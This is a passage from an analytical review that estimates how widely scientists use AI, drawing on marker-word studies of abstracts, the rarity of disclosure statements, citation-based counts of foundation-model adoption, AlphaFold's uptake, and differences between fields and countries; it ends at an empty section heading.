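Kobak's estimate of 13.5 percent for 2024 and Siler's of 57 percent for 2025 come from different measures, so the fourfold difference between them does not mean that the use of language models quadrupled in a year. Siler's figure for 2024, as Holzwarth and colleagues list it, was 36 percent, about 2.7 times Kobak's for the same year. From 2024 to 2025, Siler's figure grew by a factor of about 1.6.

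In the other series, the estimate grew from 2024 to 2025 by a factor of 1.8 for engineering abstracts, 1.7 for biomedical abstracts and 1.5 for full biomedical papers. These studies found similar growth with different methods and texts, so an increase of somewhat more than half in that year is a fairly solid finding. The level in any given year is much less certain.

Part of the factor of 2.7 comes from reading whole papers. A paper counts if a model was used in any section, and a full paper has far more text than an abstract. Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of a model in 31 percent of abstracts in 2024 but in 52 percent of full papers. Another part comes from comparing a lower bound with an estimate. Their estimate of 31 percent for biomedical abstracts is more than twice Kobak's lower bound of 13.5 percent for the same year, although the two collections of abstracts are not identical.

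Lee's Korean study isolates the effect of method best, because it applies three calculations to the same abstracts. Lee collected 398,296 Korean-language abstracts published between 2018 and August 2026. The verb 시사하다 ("suggest") appeared in 21.4 percent of the 2026 abstracts, against an expected 5.3 percent, which gives a lower bound of 16.1 percent on the share written with language models. A set of words chosen using half the journals and measured in the other half raised the bound to 33.0 percent. Holzwarth's estimator gave 72.1 percent, so the same abstracts could support calling the use of language models either modest or overwhelming.

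Estimates from the mixture method also vary between teams. Holzwarth and colleagues point to two studies of computer science abstracts from early 2024, one of which found 18 percent and the other 35 percent. The teams had used different prompts and models to generate their machine texts.

All of these series also lag behind what scientists are doing. An article published in early 2025 may have been submitted in mid-2024, so the figures for 2025 partly describe how people wrote the year before. The delay is shorter for preprints.

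### Words that come and go

"Delve" became famous as a sign of ChatGPT, and authors seem to have begun avoiding it. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracked 14,484 words through full papers in five disciplines. "Delve" was nearly absent before 2023, peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025. The paper found 71 words that rose and fell in this way, including "realm" and "intricate", but 796 that surged after 2022. An estimate based on "delve" alone would show scientists' use of language models falling in 2025, when every broader measure was rising.

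The fall has two possible explanations, which are hard to separate. Authors may delete words that they know will arouse suspicion. An earlier study that Lee summarises supports this, finding that "delve" declined after people began to discuss it publicly, while less notorious marker words kept rising. Newer models may also use different words. Lee had five models write 1,437 abstracts and compared their vocabulary with that of real ones. A Korean model from late 2024 favoured the words that peaked in real abstracts in 2024, and the set of markers in published abstracts changed between 2025 and 2026 in a way that fits a change of models.

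An old list of words misses more and more text as time passes. The engineering study deals with this by choosing new words for each year. Liang's method has a similar problem, because text from one generation of models becomes a poor guide to text from the next. Words that language models avoid may remain useful evidence for longer, because an author can easily delete "delve" but is less likely to notice that a model has removed "good". Bekkerman and colleagues found 199 words that declined in use after 2022, including "good", "show" and "happen".

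### When people start to sound like chatbots

The opposite error, counting human writing as machine-written, arises if people pick up the vocabulary themselves. A scientist who reads many machine-edited papers may start to write "underscore" without using a model. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) examines 22.1 million words of unscripted speech from science and technology podcasts and reports a moderate rise in words that language models use unusually often, while ordinary synonyms showed no clear trend. Because the speech was unscripted, the rise did not come from pasted chatbot text, but the study does not establish whether AI caused it.

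Kobak and colleagues expect this effect to be much smaller and slower than direct editing, which seems right for 2024, but it could matter more for the high estimates of 2025. To compare countries, Holzwarth and colleagues used a fixed list of 251 marker words, and 95 percent of all the 2025 papers contained at least one of them. Their estimate of 68 percent on this list implies that they expected about 84 percent of papers to contain one without any help from AI. If human habits had shifted and the right figure were 90 percent, six points higher, the same papers would give an estimate of (0.95 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90), or 50 percent, which is 18 points lower.

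Marker words increasingly appear together in the same papers, which suggests that language models still account for most of their use. In *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2025) tracked 12 such words in 2.4 million full texts. In 2022, papers that used "underscore" were hardly more likely than others to use "pivotal" (a correlation of 0.03), but by 2024 the correlation was 0.45. The share of papers that used "underscore" at least six times rose more than a hundredfold between 2022 and 2025. If authors were picking up individual words, the words would probably be more scattered. However, an author who had absorbed the whole style would also use them together, and Kousha and Thelwall say their counts cannot rule this out.

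A more basic objection, which Lee takes from Topaz and Bahl, is that a change in vocabulary is not a calibrated measure of how many people use AI. Lee partly answers this by running the calculation on years before ChatGPT, when the right answer is zero. The single-word bound was between 0.1 and 2.2 percentage points and the bound from a set of words never exceeded 2.9, so the method's false positives were small. This makes the rise hard to dismiss as noise, but the 33 and 72 percent figures are still uncalibrated.

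### A polished sentence counts like a drafted one

Suppose one biologist writes a discussion section and asks a chatbot to improve the English, while another gives the chatbot three bullet points and pastes in whatever comes back. Both papers may contain the same marker words. None of these methods can reliably tell the two papers apart, although the second biologist has handed over much more of the thinking.

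The methods seem to miss the lightest help. When Liang and colleagues had a model proofread a sample of abstracts, their estimate rose by only about one percentage point. Lee found that polishing with a simple editing prompt could not account for the vocabulary of the 2026 Korean abstracts, even if every author had used it. Much of what the estimates detect is therefore probably rewriting or drafting, and they largely leave out scientists who use a model only for minor corrections.

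Even drafting is weak evidence of depth of use, meaning how much of the research itself a scientist gives to AI. Holzwarth's 89 percent counts every paper with signs of a language model anywhere in its four main sections, so it can include a team that used a chatbot for ten minutes during a three-year project. When Holzwarth and colleagues compared passages of equal length from December 2025 papers, they found such signs in 68 percent of passages from discussion sections and 32 percent of those from methods sections.

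The share of papers written with a model can also differ from the share of scientists who use one for writing. In *Nature*'s 2025 poll on writing papers with AI, 28 percent of researchers said they had used it to edit a paper and 8 percent to write a first draft, according to Holzwarth and colleagues' list of surveys. If three authors work on the text of each paper, and each independently has a 28 percent chance of using a model, then 63 percent of papers will involve one (1 − 0.72³). Co-authors do not choose independently in practice, but the example shows how a majority of papers could involve a model even if most scientists never used one for writing.

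### 76 disclosures in 75,000 papers

It would be easier to measure AI use if authors disclosed it, but few do. He and Bu (2025) of Peking University, in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-assisted Academic Writing*, examined 5,114 leading journals and found that about 70 percent had a policy on AI, nearly always one that allows its use and requires authors to declare it. They then searched the full texts of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found such declarations in 76, or 0.1 percent.

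The share of papers disclosing AI use rose from 0.01 percent in early 2023 to 0.43 percent in the first quarter of 2025. He and Bu estimate that by then about 40 papers showed statistical evidence of AI use for every one that disclosed it. That implies that about 17 percent of the literature used AI, which is low compared with the estimates for 2025 above, so the real gap may be wider. The ratio compares two percentages because He and Bu used a version of the mixture method, which cannot identify which individual papers used AI without disclosing it.

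Their search probably missed some declarations because it covered only the methods and acknowledgements sections, while some journals ask for the statement just before the references, in the cover letter or in the submission system. A better search might find several times as many declarations, but it would need to find about 40 times as many to close the gap.

Liang and colleagues found a somewhat higher disclosure rate when they checked 200 computer science preprints from February 2024 by hand. Two of them (1%) disclosed the use of a language model, which is still very low for the field with the highest estimated use.

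A journal's AI policy seems to make little difference. AI use grew equally fast in journals with and without one, and two thirds of the papers with a disclosure appeared in journals that have a policy. About 70 percent of the journals have one, so this is roughly the share to expect if authors ignored the policies. He and Bu did not know when each journal introduced its policy, and they acknowledge that some may have been too new to have an effect.

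They suggest that authors are unsure how much help they need to declare, and fear that editors and reviewers will think less of their work. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI use* (2026) emphasises the fear, but the uncertainty is plausible too. According to Physics World's *Scientists are failing to disclose their use of AI despite journal mandates* (2026), IOP Publishing "encourages" authors to be transparent about generative AI, and an author who used it only to improve their English could reasonably think that this did not apply to them.

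Counts of papers that declare AI use are therefore nearly useless for measuring how many scientists use AI, and they are also a poor guide to growth. If He and Bu's sample is spread evenly over the period, it contains about 8,000 papers per quarter, so the 0.01 percent that declared AI use in early 2023 is about one paper. The 43-fold rise since then may reflect greater willingness to disclose as much as greater use.

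Declarations may also misrepresent what scientists use AI for. Kousha and Thelwall cite an earlier finding that 80 percent of acknowledgements of ChatGPT in papers concerned editing and proofreading. Scientists may mostly use it that way, but they may also declare this use more readily because it is the least embarrassing to admit.

Anonymous surveys are much less affected by this underreporting. In *Nature*'s survey, 28 percent of respondents said they had edited a paper with AI, about 65 times the highest disclosure rate that He and Bu found in print. Some respondents may still not admit to using AI, but most of the reluctance seems to be about what editors and reviewers will see.

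## How many papers use AI as a research instrument?

Some papers use AI in the research itself, for example when ecologists use an image-recognition model to count the animals in 100,000 photographs. Researchers have looked for such papers by classifying titles and abstracts, counting citations of AI models, or reading the sentences around each citation to see whether the authors used the model. Their estimates for single recent years range from 1.5 to nearly 9 percent of papers, mainly because the studies count different things.

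### Searching titles and abstracts

In *Oil & Water?*, Duede, Dolan and colleagues (2024) searched for AI vocabulary in the abstracts of 77.4 million English-language papers from 20 fields, published between 1985 and 2022. They began with a few obvious terms, such as "machine learning" and "deep neural network". For each term, they used a program trained on AI papers from arXiv to add the ten terms that occur in the most similar contexts. AI experts then removed ambiguous terms, such as "ML", which can also mean millilitre, and added missing ones. The team repeated both steps twice. A paper counted as "AI-engaged" if its abstract contained at least one term from the final list.

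By this measure, nearly 9 percent of the papers from 2022 were AI-engaged. Duede and colleagues report that engagement had grown by 1,293 percent since 1985. Nearly all of that growth came before ChatGPT.

"Engaged" covers a computer scientist who invents a new kind of neural network, a biologist who uses one to classify cells, and a philosopher who writes about the ethics of doing so. The 9 percent therefore includes many papers that do not use AI as an instrument. It also leaves out papers that mention AI only in the methods section.

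Duede and colleagues also checked whether the growth came from a few new specialist journals. For each field and year, they used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequally AI-engaged papers were distributed across journals. The coefficient is 0 if every journal has the same percentage of such papers and 1 if a single journal publishes all of them. The distribution rapidly became more equal in every field over the last decade of the data, so AI was spreading into ordinary journals. But as the papers spread, their content became more like that of AI papers in computer science and less like that of other papers in their own field.

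Hao, Xu and colleagues give a narrower count in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, published in *Nature*. To measure the use of AI separately from its invention, they left out computer science and mathematics, where most new AI methods appear. Their dataset contains 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology.

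In the 2024 preprint *Artificial Intelligence Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus*, Hao and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to recognise AI papers instead of choosing keywords. The first examples of AI papers came from eight AI journals and conferences, and the counterexamples were a random 1 percent of the remaining papers. They then used the trained classifier to find other journals that mostly published AI papers, which gave them better examples for a second round of training.

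Twelve experts checked the classifier's results by labelling 1,320 papers by hand, with three experts reading each paper. The experts almost always agreed, and the classifier achieved an F1 score of 0.875 against their labels. This score combines the share of flagged papers that are AI papers with the share of AI papers that the classifier finds, and a perfect classifier would score 1. The result is good, but AI papers are so rare in this collection that small errors matter. If the classifier wrongly flagged one in 400 ordinary papers, about 100,000 of the papers it identified would be mistakes.

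It identified 310,957 papers, or 0.75 percent of the total. This figure averages over 46 years, and in most of them very few scientists used AI, so the current share must be higher. The count also includes a lot of old technology. The most common methods include support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and principal component analysis, which statisticians used to summarise many variables in a few long before anyone called it AI. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they miss subtle uses of AI and those that authors don't mention.

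The newest count, from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, is about 80,150 AI-related publications in the natural sciences in 2025, 26 percent more than the year before. At that rate, the number would double every three years. These publications made up 6.8 percent of the natural sciences' output, up from less than 1 percent in 2010. The report includes mathematics among the physical sciences, so some of the papers probably develop AI methods without applying them to anything else. It also cautions that counting papers that mention AI does not measure the quality of the discoveries AI makes possible.

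### From a citation to a use

Citation counts can be used to estimate how many scientists use a particular AI model, such as AlphaFold, by counting the papers that cite the one that introduced it. This method finds users who never mention AI in their abstracts. But it also counts papers that cite AlphaFold in the introduction as an example of recent progress and then report unrelated work.

Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, measured how much difference this makes. They work at MIT FutureTech, one of Google's partners in the survey described earlier. They selected 1,629 foundation models from Epoch AI's list of 2,100 AI systems. Foundation models are large pretrained models that are expensive to build but that others can reuse for many tasks, and they include models for language, images, proteins and speech.

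They found 522,248 papers that cite at least one of these models. From these papers they extracted 1.43 million citations, each with three sentences of context, and had GPT-4.1-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, sort them into three categories:

- **Background:** the authors mention the model but do not apply it.
- **Use:** they apply the model as it is, for example to classify images.
- **Customisation:** they train the model further, usually on their own data, before applying it.

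Trišović and colleagues counted a paper as customising a model if any of its citations showed customisation, as using one if any showed use but none showed customisation, and as background otherwise. They use "adoption" to mean use and customisation together.

A single misclassified citation can make a paper count as an adopter, so the risk of error rises with the number of citations. In a hand-checked sample, GPT-4.1-mini misclassified 2.8 percent of background citations as use and 1.8 percent as customisation, or 4.6 percent in total. A paper with one background citation therefore has a 4.6 percent chance of wrongly counting as an adopter. With ten, the chance is 1 − 0.954¹⁰, or 38 percent, if the errors are independent.

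To correct for this, Trišović and colleagues labelled more papers by hand, estimated the share of false positives among papers with different numbers of citations, and subtracted the false positives. Without the correction, they would have overstated adoption by 22 percent and customisation by 124 percent. They also weighted some papers more heavily to represent paywalled papers, which they could not read.

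| Share of all publications | 2016 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Background mention only | 0.19% | 2.5% |
| Use | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| Customisation | 0.004% | 0.3% |
| Adoption (use or customisation) | 0.06% | 1.5% |

Adoption grew 25-fold in eight years, or about 50 percent a year. Trišović and colleagues estimate that 60,500 papers used a foundation model in 2023 and that another 20,700 papers customised one.

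The table also shows how much citation counts overstate adoption. In 2024, about 4 percent of publications cited a foundation model, but only 1.5 percent adopted one, so counting every citation as a use would have overstated adoption by 167 percent. Over the last five years of the data, the overstatement was 160 percent.

This method also misses some uses. If authors cite a model once in the introduction and apply it later without citing it again, their paper counts as background. A scientist who asks ChatGPT to write an analysis script may not cite it at all. Trišović and colleagues see an advantage in leaving out uncited uses. Journals expect authors to report what readers need to interpret and replicate the results, so a model that appears in the paper was probably important to the research.

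This argument is sound for image classifiers and protein models, which are hard to leave out of a methods section. It is weaker for chatbots, because authors rarely declare using them. Authors who don't disclose using a chatbot to edit their prose may not disclose using one to choose a statistical test. The 1.5 percent figure is probably a good estimate for models that scientists treat as part of their method, but too low for language models used to help with the analysis.

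### Why the estimates disagree

Trišović and colleagues note that earlier estimates of AI adoption in science ran from 0.75 percent "by 2025" to 5.3 percent by 2021. These figures aren't comparable, so they don't show that adoption fell. The lower one, from Hao and colleagues, is an average since 1980, which makes it a poor guide to 2025, and it excludes computer science. The higher one comes from a bibliometric study by Hajkowicz and colleagues that extends to the social sciences, arts and humanities.

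| Count | What it includes | Fields | Period | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | AI methods evident from title and abstract | Six natural sciences | 1980–2025, pooled | 0.75% |
| Trišović and colleagues | Use or customisation of a foundation model | All | 2024 | 1.5% |
| Stanford HAI | AI-related publications | Natural sciences | 2025 | 6.8% |
| Duede and colleagues | Any AI term in the abstract | 20 fields, including computer science | 2022 | Nearly 9% |

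The share of papers that use AI of any kind probably lies between 1.5 and 9 percent. None of the figures above measures it exactly. The 1.5 percent figure counts only pretrained models, so it leaves out small models that scientists train from scratch, and the 9 percent figure includes papers that only discuss AI.

Even 9 percent is far below the roughly half of scientists who told pollsters they use AI every week. Papers and people are different units, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Most of the AI use that scientists report in surveys does not seem to be part of their published methods.

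### Old models and small ones

In every field in the MIT study, the average model scientists adopted was more than three years old when the paper using it appeared, and in several fields it was five or six.

Some of this delay is unavoidable, because research takes time. Hill and Stein (2026) report in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that in structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins, the median time from collecting data to depositing a finished structure is 11 months. The structure becomes public five months after that, usually when the paper appears. A structural biologist who chose the newest AI model on the day of the experiment would therefore publish when that model was about 16 months old. If other fields work at a similar speed, this explains roughly 40 percent of a 3.3-year lag, the shortest in the study, but less than a quarter of a six-year lag.

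A constant lag would not by itself contradict a capability-driven forecast, because science would still follow AI capabilities at the same pace, a few years later. A growing lag would be a bigger problem, and there are slight signs of one. Trišović and colleagues report model ages for twelve fields. In ten of them, papers published since 2023 used somewhat older models than papers from 2019 to 2024 as a whole. But the differences are at most 0.7 years, and they may arise simply because few widely used foundation models existed before the 2010s, so scientists in 2019 had few old models to choose from.

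AI developers measure a model's size by its number of parameters, the numbers it learns in training. In 2015, the mean size of the models scientists adopted was 5.4 times that of the models developers were building. Scientists were mostly using image-recognition models such as AlexNet, VGG and ResNet, which were large for their time. They kept using models of about the same size while developers built larger ones. By 2024, the mean size of new models was 6.9 times that of adopted models, so the ratio had shifted by a factor of about 37 in nine years.

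Nearly three quarters of the models scientists adopted in 2024 had fewer than a billion parameters, whereas nearly three quarters of those developers built had a billion or more. Trišović and colleagues estimate that, by 2024, scientists had adopted models with over 100 billion parameters, such as GPT-4, fewer than 10,000 times. They conclude that scientists are getting only part of the benefit of recent progress, because larger models tend to be more capable.

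This conclusion is fair for models that do the same job, but scientists and developers concentrate on different jobs. About half of all foundation models are language models, and 18 percent are vision models, which process images. Among the models that scientists adopted in 2024, nearly half were vision models and 29 percent were language models. A small vision model may be enough for a task such as telling foxes from badgers in photographs.

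The difference in the mix of model types would produce a gap in size even if scientists were not behind developers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both groups used only language models with 10 billion parameters and vision models with 100 million. The mean model built would still be about twice as large as the mean model adopted. A fairer test would compare sizes separately for vision models and language models.

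A smaller model can outperform a larger one at the same task. Stanford HAI reports that GPN-Star, a genomics model with 200 million parameters, outperformed one with 40 billion. MSA Pairformer, with 111 million parameters, beat the previous leading methods on ProteinGym, a standard test for protein models.

Trişović and colleagues offer some evidence that model size matters. Among papers published since 2020, a tenfold increase in the model's parameters is associated with 1.2 times as many citations and a journal impact factor (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles) that is 0.9 higher, after adjusting for year and field. They call this evidence "suggestive", which seems right. A well-funded laboratory can afford to run large models and is also more likely to publish in prominent journals, so model size may not be the cause.

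Scientists may also have good reasons to accept a smaller model. Of the models they have adopted since 2019, 78 percent are open-weight, so anyone can download and modify them. Scientists customised open models in 40 percent of adoptions and closed ones in 18 percent. Someone who needs to retrain a model on their own microscope images may be better off with a small open model than with a much larger one available only through a company's website.

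These habits were changing in the last years of the data. The mean size of adopted models quadrupled between 2022 and 2024, and the use of closed models grew by 423 percent a year from 2020 to 2023, compared with 24 percent for open models. The data end in 2024, so they cannot show whether scientists have since caught up. For the years covered, the models' age is better evidence of a lag than their size.

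### AlphaFold

AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has the best-documented uptake of any specialised AI tool. Hill and Stein report that determining a protein's shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. In July 2021, Google DeepMind released the program's code and 365,000 predicted structures. A year later, it had published predictions for over 200 million proteins, nearly all those known. Biologists can download these predictions for free without running the program.

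AlphaFold 2 accounted for 41 percent of foundation model adoptions in biology and 56 percent in chemistry in papers from 2019 to 2024, according to Trišović and colleagues. Biologists' continued use of it also raises the average age of the models in use.

Counts of AlphaFold use vary widely. Google DeepMind claims over three million users for the database of predictions, presumably including students who looked up one protein. In *AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2*, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) link 550,000 publications to the program and estimate that 218,000 of them use elements of it in their methods. The Innovation Growth Lab, which published the report, acknowledges Google DeepMind's support for the work.

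The 550,000 publications include papers that cite one of three core AlphaFold papers and papers linked to them only through a chain of citations, so a paper can be counted even if its authors never looked at an AlphaFold prediction. The 218,000 figure is more relevant because it takes into account why authors cite the earlier work, but it still seems high for direct use. Trišović and colleagues found only about 81,000 papers in 2023 that adopted any foundation model. Many of the 218,000 probably built on someone else's use of AlphaFold.

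A better estimate needs a complete list of the work in which scientists could have used AlphaFold 2. Structural biology has one, because journals require authors to deposit new structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, analysed 245,396 structures from the archive and checked whether the papers describing them cited AlphaFold 2. Of the structures deposited in 2024, three years after the program's release, 20.5 percent had a paper that cited it.

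The reported share of new structures linked to AlphaFold 2 is 38.7 percent for cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen proteins, and 20.2 percent for X-ray crystallography, which infers protein shapes from how crystals scatter X-rays. Nearly all new structures come from one of these methods, so the overall share should lie well between the two figures. The reported overall share does not, so the three percentages probably refer to different sets of structures. The safe conclusion is that between a fifth and two fifths of new structures had a link to AlphaFold 2 by 2024.

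Sun and colleagues found that this share rose along an S-shaped curve, which a logistic model describes well. In its usual form, the model is:

growth in the share per year = r × s × (1 − s / K)

Here *s* is the share of structures linked to AlphaFold, *K* is the ceiling it approaches, and *r* sets the speed of growth. When *s* is small, growth is almost proportional to *s*, so uptake accelerates as more users introduce the tool to others. As *s* approaches *K*, the last factor shrinks towards zero and growth stops. Data up to late 2022 were enough to predict this levelling off. Sun and colleagues conclude that AlphaFold spread with unprecedented speed but followed a similar path to many earlier tools.

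The ceiling may mean that the remaining scientists have little use for the tool, or that they use it but no longer cite it. Citations are a weak guide here, but Hill and Stein have evidence that does not depend on them. Scientists can turn experimental data into a three-dimensional model faster and more accurately if they start from a similar structure as a template. The archive records which techniques and templates they use. Before AlphaFold, scientists studying a truly new protein had no such template. After its release, the use of template methods rose sharply, mainly for proteins without a similar experimental structure. Scientists who already had a good template had less to gain, which could explain why the curve levelled off well below 100 percent.

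AlphaFold has continued to spread among biologists who use protein structures but do not determine them. Sun and colleagues used a language model to classify papers about genes by whether they drew on structural knowledge. The share of papers that drew on it rose by 0.10 percentage points a year before 2021 and by 0.46 points a year afterwards. Most of the extra growth came from papers that cite AlphaFold.

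AlphaFold is therefore a counterexample to the claim that scientists are slow to take up AI. They adopted it within about three years because it was free, solved a problem they already had, and fitted into their existing experiments, a combination few other AI tools have offered.

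## Why does uptake differ between fields, and what holds non-users back?

AlphaFold suited structural biology unusually well. How quickly a field appears to take up AI in general depends on the measure. The table compares fields on three: scientists who told HSE that they use generative AI, sentences in abstracts that show signs of language model use, and papers that use or customise a foundation model. The HSE figures come from CNews, and most of the abstract figures come from the United Nations University's summary of Liang's study.

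| Field | Scientists who use generative AI (HSE, May 2026) | Machine-written sentences in abstracts (Liang and colleagues, September 2024) | Papers that adopt a foundation model (Trišović and colleagues, 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social sciences | 89% | – | at most 4.3% |
| Engineering | 84–87% | 18% (electrical engineering and systems science) | 4.3% |
| Medicine and biology | 84–87% | 10.3% (biology preprints) | at most 4.3% |
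| Physics | 84–87% (all natural sciences) | 9.8% | at most 4.3% |
| Mathematics | 84–87% (all natural sciences) | 7.7% | at most 4.3% |
| Computer science | – | 22.5% | 19% |
| Agricultural sciences | 76–77% | – | at most 4.3% |
| Humanities | 76–77% | – | 38% in linguistics, otherwise at most 4.3% |

Engineering ranks third of the 23 fields in the last column, at 4.3 percent, behind linguistics and computer science, so the other 20 fields are no higher than 4.3 percent.

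The ranking of fields changes from column to column. Humanities scholars are among the least likely to say they use AI, yet linguistics, which HSE counts as one of the humanities, has by far the largest share of papers that adopt a foundation model. This is probably partly because the database behind the MIT study can assign a paper to several fields, so a computer scientist's paper on machine translation may count as linguistics too.

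Social scientists lead the first column but not the last, probably because much of their chatbot use doesn't appear in a paper's methods. HSE's figures combine mathematicians with other natural scientists, and about 85 percent of that group uses generative AI. Yet mathematicians have the lowest share of machine-written sentences. They may use chatbots for tasks other than writing, or they may use them less than other natural scientists do.

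The size of the differences also depends on the measure. Reported use varies by only 13 percentage points between fields, but the share of machine-written sentences is three times as high in computer science as in mathematics. The share of papers that adopt a foundation model is nine times as high in linguistics as in engineering. Fields differ much more in whether scientists build AI into their research than in whether they use it at all.

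Small gaps between columns mean little, because the studies cover different countries and years. HSE surveyed only Russians, and more than half of those who use generative AI use it to translate from Russian into other languages. The text estimates have also become outdated quickly. The blog post *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?* (telescoper, 2026) discusses a new estimate that over half of recent astronomy papers on arXiv had help from a language model. That is five times the figure for physics in the table, but it is about two years newer and counts papers instead of sentences.

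### Does the field's material explain it?

Fields may take up AI when they work with something a model can process. This explanation predicts well which kind of model a field uses. Trišović and colleagues found that language models are the most common foundation models only in linguistics, psychology and economics, where much of the data is text. Models built for biology lead in biology and chemistry, and vision models lead in many other fields. The use of AI for code also fits the explanation. In the HSE survey, 32 percent of natural scientists and 32 percent of engineers use generative AI for code, compared with 4 percent of humanities scholars.

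It predicts the amount of adoption less well. Economists and psychologists have plenty of text to analyse, yet at most 4.3 percent of papers in either field adopt a foundation model, so suitable material isn't enough for wide adoption, though it may be necessary.

The amount of data a field has should also matter, since most models need many examples to learn from. An astrophysicist told Стрельцова and colleagues that his group had to find six thousand galaxies among six million, which was hopeless by eye, so they turned to machine learning. An archaeologist said that her field has little material, much of it fragmentary, and that someone has to type in the old paper records by hand. Another archaeologist said that AI had so far had minimal influence on the field.

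Chemistry and biology also fit this explanation. Use of foundation models grew by 162 percent a year in chemistry and 107 percent a year in biology over the three years to 2023, faster than in any other field with enough data to analyse. Much of this growth came from AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind could train because structural biologists had spent decades adding protein structures to the Protein Data Bank.

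But data can be plentiful for one problem and scarce for another in the same field. A biologist in the Russian interviews said that identification apps recognise the most common species, perhaps 5 percent of all plants and animals, while the databases lack 90 percent of the rare ones. A linguist said that existing models handled English and Russian speech well, but her team sometimes had to consider training its own for dialects. Стрельцова and colleagues conclude that poor or scarce data is an equally serious problem in every field. Thirty interviews can't establish that, but they suggest that data better explains why some problems get an AI model than why some fields do.

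### Does it depend on how easily scientists can check the output?

A scientist can hand work to an unreliable tool if mistakes are easy to catch. A programmer, for example, can run a script and see whether it works. In one medical project in the Russian interviews, an expert needed eight hours to interpret a single MRI scan, so checking a model's reading of thousands of scans would take a great deal of expert time.

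Buntz (2026), in *Sapio survey finds 45% of scientists using unauthorized AI tools*, reports some evidence that scientists think this way. Sapio Sciences, which sells electronic laboratory notebooks, surveyed 150 scientists, mostly in the drug and diagnostics industries. Eighty-one percent said they would trust an AI system's suggestions only if they could review the evidence behind them.

This doesn't show that ease of checking explains the differences between fields. Natural scientists may use AI for code because code is easy to test, or because they write more of it than historians do. Readers can check a mathematical proof line by line, yet mathematicians' abstracts have the least machine-written text. That is only weak evidence against the explanation, since writing an abstract is a different task from proving a theorem. None of the studies in the table measured how much effort checking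 takes, so the explanation is mostly untested.

### Does the cost of writing in English explain it?

Writing in English takes far more effort for some authors than for others, which matters a great deal when comparing countries, as the next section shows. It explains less of the difference between fields. Computer scientists, physicists and mathematicians all post papers in English on arXiv, and nobody has shown that computer scientists find it three times as hard as mathematicians do.

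Kobak and colleagues suggest two other reasons why computational fields lead. Computer scientists may know language models better and be more willing to use them, and their journals often publish faster, so changes in how people write show up sooner. Faster journals can't explain the gap in the table, because the figures for computer science and mathematics come from preprints.

Some direct evidence supports familiarity with AI as an explanation. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Non-English-Speaking and Less Established Scientists* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) analysed over two million biomedical papers from 2021 to 2024. After ChatGPT's release, the machine-written share of the text rose by 1.2 percentage points more among authors who had already published AI research than among those who had not. This difference is much smaller than the gap of almost 15 points between computer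 science and mathematics, so other factors must also contribute to that gap, unless familiarity matters much more outside biomedicine.

Competition may explain part of the difference between fields. An account of Liang's study in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports higher estimates of LLM use in crowded research areas and among first authors who post preprints often. These authors have the most to gain from writing quickly, and computer science may have more of them.

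### Why British papers show so little AI

Uptake differs more between countries than between most fields. The news report *9 из 10 научных биомедицинских статей к концу 2025 года написаны* (2026) gives estimates from Holzwarth and colleagues of the share of biomedical papers published in 2025 that show traces of language model use. The share was 85 percent in South Korea, 82 percent in China and 80 percent in Taiwan, but only 28 percent in the United Kingdom. It was 37 percent across all mainly English-speaking countries and 72 percent in the rest of the world.

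The direction of this difference is convincing, but the low figures are less reliable. Before 2023, papers from non-English-speaking countries contained marker words less often than papers from English-speaking ones. By 2025, the rates were almost the same. The estimates therefore differ mainly because the two groups had different rates before 2023.

Some invented numbers that roughly reproduce the published estimates show why this matters. Suppose that 95 percent of papers in both groups now contain a marker word, and that without AI the share would have been 83 percent in non-English-speaking countries and 92 percent in English-speaking ones. Holzwarth's method divides the rise by the largest rise possible:

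- Non-English-speaking countries: (0.95 − 0.83) / (1 − 0.83) = 71 percent.
- English-speaking countries: (0.95 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 38 percent.

If each starting share were one percentage point higher, the first estimate would fall only to 69 percent, but the British one would fall to 29 percent. A small error in estimating how British authors would have written without AI could therefore change the British figure a lot.

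Liu and colleagues find a much smaller gap with a different method, which estimates the share of sentences that a model wrote. They stress that this share grew by about 400 percent in non-English-speaking countries, from 4 to 20 percent, and by 183 percent in English-speaking ones, from 6 to 17 percent. These growth rates are misleading because the starting figures date from before ChatGPT, so they must consist mostly of false positives. The rate is higher in non-English-speaking countries partly because their starting error was smaller. In percentage points, the increases were 16 and 11, which is still a clear difference but a much smaller one.

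Their comparison of individual countries is more informative, because it uses a measure of how well adults speak English. The machine-written share rose less in countries with better English (rank correlation −0.65). It went from 5 to 8 percent in the Netherlands, which ranks first for English, and from 4 to 14 percent in China, which ranks 91st. Dutch scientists aren't native speakers either, so the difficulty of writing in English seems to matter, rather than whether it is one's first language.

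Countries differ in much besides language, including wealth, which Siler found to be a key predictor alongside proximity to English. Comparing doctoral students within the United States avoids part of this problem. Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026), in *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, searched nearly all US dissertations in science, technology, engineering and mathematics from 2019 to 2026. They found AI-generated writing in 29 percent of those filed in 2026, and it was more common among students from non-English-speaking countries. Many of these students share supervisors, rules and software with their American classmates, so language probably accounts for a good part of the difference.

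Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) also report that researchers with Asian names gained the most output from adopting language models. A name is a crude guide to someone's proficiency in English, but the result suggests the same thing.

### Elite universities and new publishers

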